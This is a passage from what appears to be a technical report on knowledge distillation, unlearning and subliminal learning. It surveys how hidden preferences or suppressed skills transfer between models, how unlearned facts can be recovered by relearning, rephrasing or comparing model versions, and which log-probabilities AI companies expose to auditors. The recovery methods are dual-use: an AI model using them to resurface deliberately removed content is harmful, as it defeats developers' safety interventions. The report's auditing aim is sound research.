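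They also looked for the part of the soft label that carries the information. Setting the smallest of 100 entries to zero badly damaged recovery in a case where the student would otherwise have reproduced the teacher. They suggest that keeping only the top *k* values might therefore prevent this kind of leak. But at a temperature of 20, even the least likely label has a noticeable probability, so setting it to zero both withholds the teacher's value and trains the student to push that logit far below the teacher's. A fairer test would leave the entry out of the loss.

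Another of their tests avoids this problem. They removed all training inputs with one label but kept that label's entry in the soft labels for other inputs. The students still did well on held-out inputs with that label, much as Hinton and colleagues' student recognised threes.

### Distilling a model after unlearning

All of these teachers would have given the held-out answers if asked. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* covers teachers that have stopped giving them. The paper uses two designs:

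- In the language design, a model with 100 million parameters learned English and Korean from about a billion tokens of each, then had to lose its Korean. The never-taught model learned only English.
- In the arithmetic design, a model with 300 million parameters learned the four basic operations, then had to lose multiplication and division. The never-taught model learned only addition and subtraction, alongside English text.

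The researchers used gradient difference, RMU or a flattening objective to make the model unlearn the unwanted skill. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 nats per token to about 35, while flattening raised it to 12.4, almost exactly the loss from a uniform guess over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens. They then trained randomly initialized students to match each unlearned model's probabilities, apparently at a temperature of 1.

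To test whether the unwanted skill had survived, each model was fine-tuned on the forget set for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and the fastest recovery was recorded. The unlearned models regained the skill quickly, while the students learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been taught it. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic design. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems, and its score on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62 per cent. The flattened teacher scored 1.3 and 80 per cent respectively.

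The oracle-matching experiment, described earlier, isolates the effect of the starting weights because its two students had almost identical outputs. The student that started from a model with the unwanted skill relearned the skill faster at every learning rate.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the paper proposes a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

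$$w_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the original to discard. With both at 1, the student starts from scratch. Training stops when the student recovers 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the original training data. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, resistance to relearning increased roughly in proportion for Korean. For arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55.

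At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. That figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. If the teacher is the same size as the student and running it takes about a third of the compute of a training step, the real figure is closer to 80 to 107 per cent. The larger saving is probably in labelling, because UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

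The results were less clear on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much data as the model's original training used.

### Learning from outputs that mean nothing

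Students can also learn a skill from outputs that have no apparent connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning and demonstrated it with a digit classifier that has ten logits for the digits and a few extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit logits. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before training and learns only to match the teacher's extra logits on images of random noise, yet it classifies real digits far better than chance.

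*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with three extra logits. The students averaged 55 per cent accuracy on real digits, ranging from 26 to 76 per cent. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), students scored 75 per cent when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 per cent, about chance, when they did not.

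A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how a small change in the weights affects the extra logits on the noise images. To a first approximation, the teacher's extra logits differ from the student's by *J*Δ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

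$$\Delta^\top\!\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first step therefore can't move against the weight change that taught the teacher to read digits, and it nearly always moves partly along it. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, it has a different *J*, and most of the difference between the two models' extra logits is unrelated to digits.

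This argument covers only the first training step and small changes. Kitkana and Arora checked the rest of training and found that 78 per cent of steps also pointed towards better digit classification, though the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the component in that direction from every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the extra logits just as well as before. A tiny but persistent bias was therefore enough to transfer the skill. Liminal training, a proposed remedy that keeps the student's outputs close to their original values early on, reduced accuracy only to 49 per cent.

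Li, Ying and colleagues found that the skill passes through the layers that the two sets of logits share. Training only those layers gave 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 8 per cent from training only the weights that produce the extra logits. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of extra logits increased from one to about ten, then levelled off. Noise images worked better than real digits. They think this is because noise activates more of the network.

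### Preferences passed between language models

In the language-model version, a teacher with a hidden preference, usually for an animal, writes sequences of numbers, and a student trains on them. Li, Ying and colleagues ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent when the teacher was unbiased. These students learn from text alone, so the effect doesn't depend on access to the teacher's probabilities.

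In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's activations, to explain how a student picks up a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher writes. An instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and the vector also slightly shifts the numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to produce the same numbers acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference barely transferred.

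Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. In its tests, the effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student favoured wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13 per cent when the prompt was empty.

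*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they make a large difference. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students trained on the teacher's numbers had a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, 19 per cent did, by a median of 0.8 points.

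Tang and colleagues also used soft labels, which are more relevant to the tail. They had the student continue ordinary text, discarded any text that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities at each position. The preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Although the remaining text never mentioned the animal, words related to it appeared in the teacher's top ten tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model's.

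Restricting the loss to the teacher's top ten tokens and removing 43 tokens for animal names sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model but did not eliminate it. After these changes, almost nothing transferred from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. When the teacher and student were different models, the student was apparently learning mostly from the animal names, which were present in the soft labels but absent from the text. Filtering the training text therefore doesn't remove this information from the soft labels.

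### What could reconcile these results

Some students learn things their training data never mentions, while others fail to pick up a skill that their teacher still encodes. The table compares the main experiments:

| Experiment | Student's starting weights | Training inputs | Does the teacher still show the knowledge? | Does the student acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random facts, small networks | Its own | Other memorised inputs | Yes | Yes, with enough soft labels |
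| Random facts, GPT-2 | Same pretrained model | Other memorised sequences | Yes | Partly |
| Extra logits | Same as the teacher's | Noise | Yes, in logits hidden from the student | Partly |
| Extra logits | Different | Noise | Yes, in logits hidden from the student | No |
| Unlearned language model | Random | Ordinary text, including Korean | No | Mostly not |

Researchers tested the effect of starting weights directly in both the oracle-matching and extra-logit experiments. But random starting weights do not block transfer on their own. Behrens and Zdeborová's small student networks did not start from their teachers' weights, and in the simplest case the student solved a set of equations, for which starting weights don't matter. There must be another reason why the students of unlearned models did not learn Korean.

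The most plausible explanation is that those teachers' outputs no longer showed their knowledge of Korean. Distillation trains a student to match its teacher's outputs. An unlearned model may still encode a skill in some layers and cancel it in others, but a new student can match its outputs without learning to do either. Behrens and Zdeborová's linear teachers had no hidden layers that could hold a suppressed fact, so copying their outputs meant copying everything. The weaker result with RMU in arithmetic fits this explanation, because that teacher still showed some of the unwanted skill. However, no experiment has isolated this factor. A direct test would be to teach a model random facts, unlearn some of them, distil it at a high temperature using soft labels for the others, and check whether the student gives the unlearned answers more often than chance.

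Behrens and Zdeborová tested temperature only on teachers that still gave the answers. For a suppressed answer, a high temperature might transfer the suppression more faithfully than the answer. In the five-city example, a student trained at a temperature of 20 would learn to rank Paris last. If the teacher's log-probability for Paris is far below the never-taught level, the student could inherit this trace of suppression, and a tester might detect it even if the student had never been able to give the answer, though this is also conjecture.

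The choice of inputs matters for subliminal learning. In Li, Ying and colleagues' tests on Qwen, students trained on numbers showed the teacher's preference in 91 per cent of answers, compared with 34 per cent for students trained on medical questions. The choice of inputs does not explain the result for Korean, because those students trained on Korean text as well as English. Nobody seems to have searched for inputs that make an unlearned teacher reveal more. In Patil and colleagues' tests of model editing, rephrased questions recovered almost 30 per cent of the deleted facts, and training a student on soft labels for such questions would probably pass those facts on.

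The evidence conflicts on whether a student must share its teacher's starting weights to learn its preferences. A digit classifier's extra logits have no meaning that another network could share, but "bear" is the same token for every model with the same tokenizer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that shared starting weights are unnecessary when training on similar data produces similar internal structures anyway. This would explain why pretrained language models sometimes don't need them, but it remains a hypothesis.

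### Defences against distillation

Companies have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models, and some of the defences also affect what a student or a tester can learn from the tail. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defences that change only the text, using Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Most barely worked:

- Paraphrasing the teacher's answers had no consistent effect. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 67.8 per cent without a defence.
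- Replacing 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.2 to 7.6 out of 10 but left its mathematics and coding almost unchanged. Honest users would get the same wrong answers.
- Removing the reasoning and giving only the final answer cut the student's mathematics score to 31.4 per cent. Its coding did not suffer. Honest users would lose the explanations too.

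A provider that returns probabilities has more ways to defend against distillation than one that returns only text. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes that altering the logits can corrupt the information in soft labels without making the text less fluent, whereas a defence against copying from text has to change the text itself. Antidistillation sampling changes the text by adjusting the probabilities from which the teacher samples, so that its answers stay useful but teach a student less. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) uses this method as a test case and describes such defences as still at an early stage.

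Truncation is the simplest way to restrict soft labels. Many developers also use it in their own distillation to save storage and compute. They keep the teacher's top *k* probabilities, rescale them to add up to 1 and train on those alone. In the five-city example with *k* at 2, the student is trained on 0.88 for London and 0.12 for Rome. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that this loss has a gradient of exactly zero in the directions that control the total probability of the tail. A student that gives London 0.44, Rome 0.06 and Paris 0.50 would have the lowest possible loss, because its ratio of London to Rome matches the teacher's. Training on other prompts still changes the shared weights, so the student's tail can drift from the teacher's.

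Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found that this drift raised the probability of the student's tail and lowered the student's accuracy. To correct it, they add one artificial token that holds all the remaining probability, 0.048 in the example. The student then learns how much probability belongs in the tail, but not which tokens should have it. A copier who receives the top probabilities before rescaling can do the same by subtracting their sum from 1. Truncation therefore does little to stop a copier who wants only the teacher's visible abilities.

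Whether truncation stops hidden content from transferring depends on where that content ranks. The preference for bears transferred most strongly when Tang and colleagues kept only the top 5 to 30 tokens, and less strongly when they kept the whole vocabulary. As with an API's short list, truncation would keep an answer in second place but lose one far down the ranking, unless the list was long enough to reconstruct the rest of the distribution. Khanbayov and Kurban found that reconstruction takes *d* + 1 tokens, where *d* is the model's hidden size. For most models that means thousands of tokens, more than developers usually store.

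Altering the tail does not affect most users if they read only the text, but it could make the probabilities useless to safety testers. If a provider left the top five probabilities intact and shuffled the rest, this would corrupt both a copier's soft labels at high temperatures and a tester's comparison with never-taught models, because the tester could no longer tell whether a forgotten answer had a log probability of −9 nats or −30.

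## Which output probabilities AI companies disclose, and to whom

Truncated or shuffled probabilities matter to a tester only if a company returns probabilities at all. OpenAI and Anthropic return none for their most capable public models, and Google appears to have withdrawn them from its Gemini 3 series. The table shows the position in early December 2026:

| Company | Models | Log-probabilities returned | Evidence |
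|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | None | Official guides |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently some, with reasoning switched off | Implied by an official guide |
| Anthropic | All Claude models, including Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | None through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Official guide |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Unclear | No explicit statement |
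| Google | Gemini 3 series | None | Forum reply and user reports |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Chosen token and the top 1 to 20 | 2025 announcement and a 2026 user report |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Possibly some | Indirect |

Developers who move to GPT-6.2 must remove the settings that request log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. For the previous generation, *Using GPT-6* says developers can keep those settings only if reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, which implies they can still return log-probabilities. But Terra reasons at medium effort by default, and a decision to refuse may form during that reasoning. Log-probabilities measured with reasoning off may therefore be a poor guide to Terra's default behavior.

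Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. Anthropic's guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that this interface ignores, and states that the log-probability field in the reply is always empty. The guide directs developers to Anthropic's own tools for some other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for log-probabilities.

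Google's rules are harder to establish. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option to return the top 1 to 20 candidates at each step. But in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that the two newer models returned no log-probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply stated that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and called this "WAI" (working as intended). A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, and this one came before Gemini 4. Google (2026) released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and the announcement didn't mention log-probabilities.

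The evidence on DeepSeek is also indirect. Older documentation, reproduced in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, warned that requesting log-probabilities from the company's reasoning model would cause an error. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, does not list them as unsupported. Spring, a programming framework, includes log-probability options in its software for DeepSeek's chat API. V4 therefore probably accepts such requests, but these sources don't confirm what it returns, especially with reasoning on, which is the default.

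These rules don't matter for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the weights can compute the full logits. Such models include Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. For people who don't want to run a model themselves, some hosting companies, such as Together AI, document a log-probability option. But an open model's logits are poor evidence about a closed model from the same company, because the two may have had different safety training.

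### How the rules changed

OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for prompts in 2023. It separated logit bias from log-probabilities after Carlini and colleagues reported their extraction results in 2024. It then restricted log-probabilities further in its reasoning models. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user wrote that no reasoning model had offered them since the first, o1-preview. Another user had used them to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and lost them when switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

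GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, could run without reasoning, and users found that it returned log-probabilities again. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion from about March 2026, one user got the top five log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error whenever the user asked for more than one. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, though its mini version still failed. This looked more like a fault than a policy, since OpenAI's API has a separate error message for models that don't support log-probabilities. The September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), however, explicitly states that GPT-6 Astra does not support them, without giving a reason.

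Google made log-probabilities easier to get before it withdrew them. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of an early Gemini model hit a daily limit on such requests after three calls. According to rodrigomalara in *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, the option became generally available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, on 9 June 2025. An older version of Google Cloud's documentation allowed a list of at most five tokens, and a later version allowed 20.

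In early 2026, users reported suddenly losing access to log probabilities on Gemini models. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began rejecting requests that had worked the day before. One participant also lost access on Gemini 2.5, and *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes a similar overnight change for 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt later succeeded with 2.5 Flash, which suggests that these losses were temporary or affected only some users.

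Fewer people can now use the Gemini models that return log-probabilities. In September 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models in its Gemini API to people who had already used them. In December it announced that it would route requests for those models automatically, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface has no settings for log-probabilities.

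### Limits on sampling

Without log-probabilities, a tester has to sample, and companies have also reduced users' control over sampling. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p other than 0.99, and the OpenAI-compatible interface caps temperature at 1. Even a top-p of 0.99 excludes the penalised "Paris" in the five-city example, because London, Rome and Cairo together have a probability of 0.995.

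With the same cut-off, if the first token of a refusal has a probability above 0.99, the decoder can't pick any other opening, but a short list of log-probabilities would still show the second most likely token.

Other companies have made similar changes. GPT-6.2 doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p, and a forum user reported that OpenAI had earlier accepted only a top-p of 0.98 for some GPT-5 models. Google deprecated its temperature, top-p and top-k settings in July 2026. DeepSeek ignores temperature and top-p when reasoning is on. Leak@k scores measured on open models at a top-p of 1 may therefore overstate what a user could sample from these APIs.

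Some text watermarks change which tokens the decoder picks, so the frequency of an answer in repeated samples may differ from the probability the model gave it. Anthropic's guide mentions a watermark but doesn't describe the method, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's has this effect. The watermark may be missing when a developer changes the temperature or top-p on a model that allows it.

### Why reasoning complicates log-probabilities

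Log-probabilities would be harder to interpret for a reasoning model even if a company returned them. Such a model first writes some reasoning *r* and then an answer *a* to a question *x*. The overall probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

An API that returned log-probabilities for the answer would give ln *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*) for only the one piece of reasoning it sampled. Suppose that a model's reasoning favours refusal 99 per cent of the time, after which a compliant opening has a probability of one in a million. In the remaining 1 per cent, the reasoning favours compliance and that opening has a probability of 0.9. The opening's overall probability is about 0.009, or −4.7 nats, but 99 requests in 100 would return −13.8.

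A tester would therefore have to combine both methods by sampling the reasoning many times and reading the answer's log-probability each time. This would still work better than sampling alone when an answer is unlikely after every piece of reasoning. When the outcome depends on a rare piece of reasoning, as in this example, log-probabilities save little of the sampling. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for withholding log-probabilities in its guides.

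### The case for withholding

Companies can prevent extraction, the best-documented risk, without withholding all output probabilities. Carlini and colleagues needed thousands of full outputs to measure a model's size, which they collected using logit bias. A daily limit like the one early Gemini users faced would make this impractical for a single account, but a tester could still check a few answers.

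Distillation also needs many outputs, and a student model can learn from even a short list of probabilities. But others can still copy a model when the company returns only text. In September 2026, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that three US security agencies had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anyone who copied Claude through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface must have learned from text, because that interface returns only text. Most of the text-based defences that Jiang tested barely hindered the student, so withholding probabilities makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

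For suppressed content, the benefit of withholding log-probabilities depends on the intervention. After refusal training, the second most likely first token may be only a generic opening such as "Here", but after unlearning, the second most likely token may be the forgotten fact. If the top token has a probability of at least 0.99 and the API fixes top-p at 0.99, users can't sample that fact, so withholding log-probabilities removes the main remaining way to see it. Users are then less likely to find the content, but outside testers also lose a way to check whether the developer removed it or only suppressed it.

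### The case for disclosure

Google made the commercial case for disclosure in its announcement of the feature, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), which recommended using log-probabilities to decide when to trust a model's answer. In one example, a model classifies an ambivalent sentence about a restaurant as neutral with a log-probability of −0.0214, a probability of 0.98. A developer could automatically accept answers with a probability above 0.90 and send the rest to a person, and could also flag cases in which the top two answers have similar log-probabilities.

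Dong also describes a test on an invented knowledge base. The answer's average log-probability was closest to zero when the prompt contained the right passage, and lower when it contained a poor passage or none. The demonstration covers three scenarios, so it doesn't show how often a wrong answer would have a high average log-probability.

Unlearning can create such cases. In the penalised five-city example, a developer with a threshold of 0.80 would accept London. Log-probabilities measure how strongly a model favours some words over others, and a safety intervention can change them without making the favoured words true.

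A confidence threshold requires only the chosen token's probability, and Dong's ambiguity check requires only the top two probabilities, so a company could support both without revealing much of the tail. The chosen token's probability can still be a low-ranked one, because a sampling decoder sometimes picks an unlikely token. One forum user claimed that OpenAI masked the probabilities of tokens sampled from below the top 20, but gave no evidence.

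### Checking whether a served model has changed

Log-probabilities can also show that a company has changed the model behind an API. Safety test results for one version may not apply to the next. Some changes are public. In October 2026, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI regularly updates the model behind its "chat-latest" name. Users need their own test to detect changes that a company doesn't announce.

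A short calculation shows how much log-probabilities help. Suppose that a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If a measurement varies with standard deviation σ₁ before the change and σ₂ after it, and the change shifts its average by Δ, the number of measurements needed from each version is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

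The table applies this to two changes in the probability of a single token. It assumes that log-probabilities vary by 0.05 nats between identical requests.

| Change in the token's probability | Samples needed from each version | Log-probability requests needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 9,800 | 26 |
| 0.0001 to 0.0002 | 235,000 | 1 |

The second row applies only if the API returns a value for such an unlikely token, and most short lists would leave it out. For the first row, the chosen token's log-probability is enough, as long as the tester compares requests in which the decoder picked the same token.

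Full rankings can reveal even smaller changes, such as the single training step that Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues tested on Pythia 70M. Because they had the weights of this small open model, their rankings were complete and free of noise, so the result doesn't show what an API user could achieve.

A very sensitive test could raise an alarm even when a model's weights have not changed. Changes to the software or hardware that runs a model can alter the rounding in its calculations, and therefore its log-probabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster without changing its weights, an update that could trigger such an alarm.

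A tester would also need control questions like Kaleem's to tell unlearning from other changes. But comparing two versions of a model can recover the removed text, as Wu and colleagues showed. A company that discloses log-probabilities for both versions therefore helps auditors verify a deletion but makes it easier for others to recover what was deleted.

### Access for approved testers

A company could give auditors more access than it gives the public. OpenAI already gives approved users additional access to some of its models. Its changelog describes Daybreak, a programme for approved cybersecurity defenders, which has one tier for general-purpose models and a separately approved tier for models trained for tasks such as penetration testing. Since October 2026, approved organisations have also been able to use GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research. The entries on these programmes don't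 mention log-probabilities, but they show that OpenAI can vet users and give them different permissions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. An agreement that promised "grey-box" access might still not include logits, because the term covers several kinds of access and a developer could offer only one.

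An auditor could make the comparison with a never-taught model without full logits, by submitting questions with known answers and receiving only the log-probability of each answer. An audit the size of Kaleem's, with 48 forgotten people and 48 controls, would need 96 such lookups for each model.

To extract a hidden size of 4,096 from single values, a user would have to look up at least 4,097 tokens for each of at least 4,097 prompts, or about 17 million lookups. A limit of a few thousand lookups would therefore allow the audit and block that form of extraction. The company would still have to vet the auditors, because an auditor could use the same kind of lookup to confirm a guess about someone's private data.

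The auditor would also need some assurance that the lookups came from the model the public uses. A company could send an auditor's questions to a different model, much as Yang and Yeung's router did. Access to the weights would let an auditor run relearning tests on a copy, but the auditor would still have to confirm that the public model uses the same weights.
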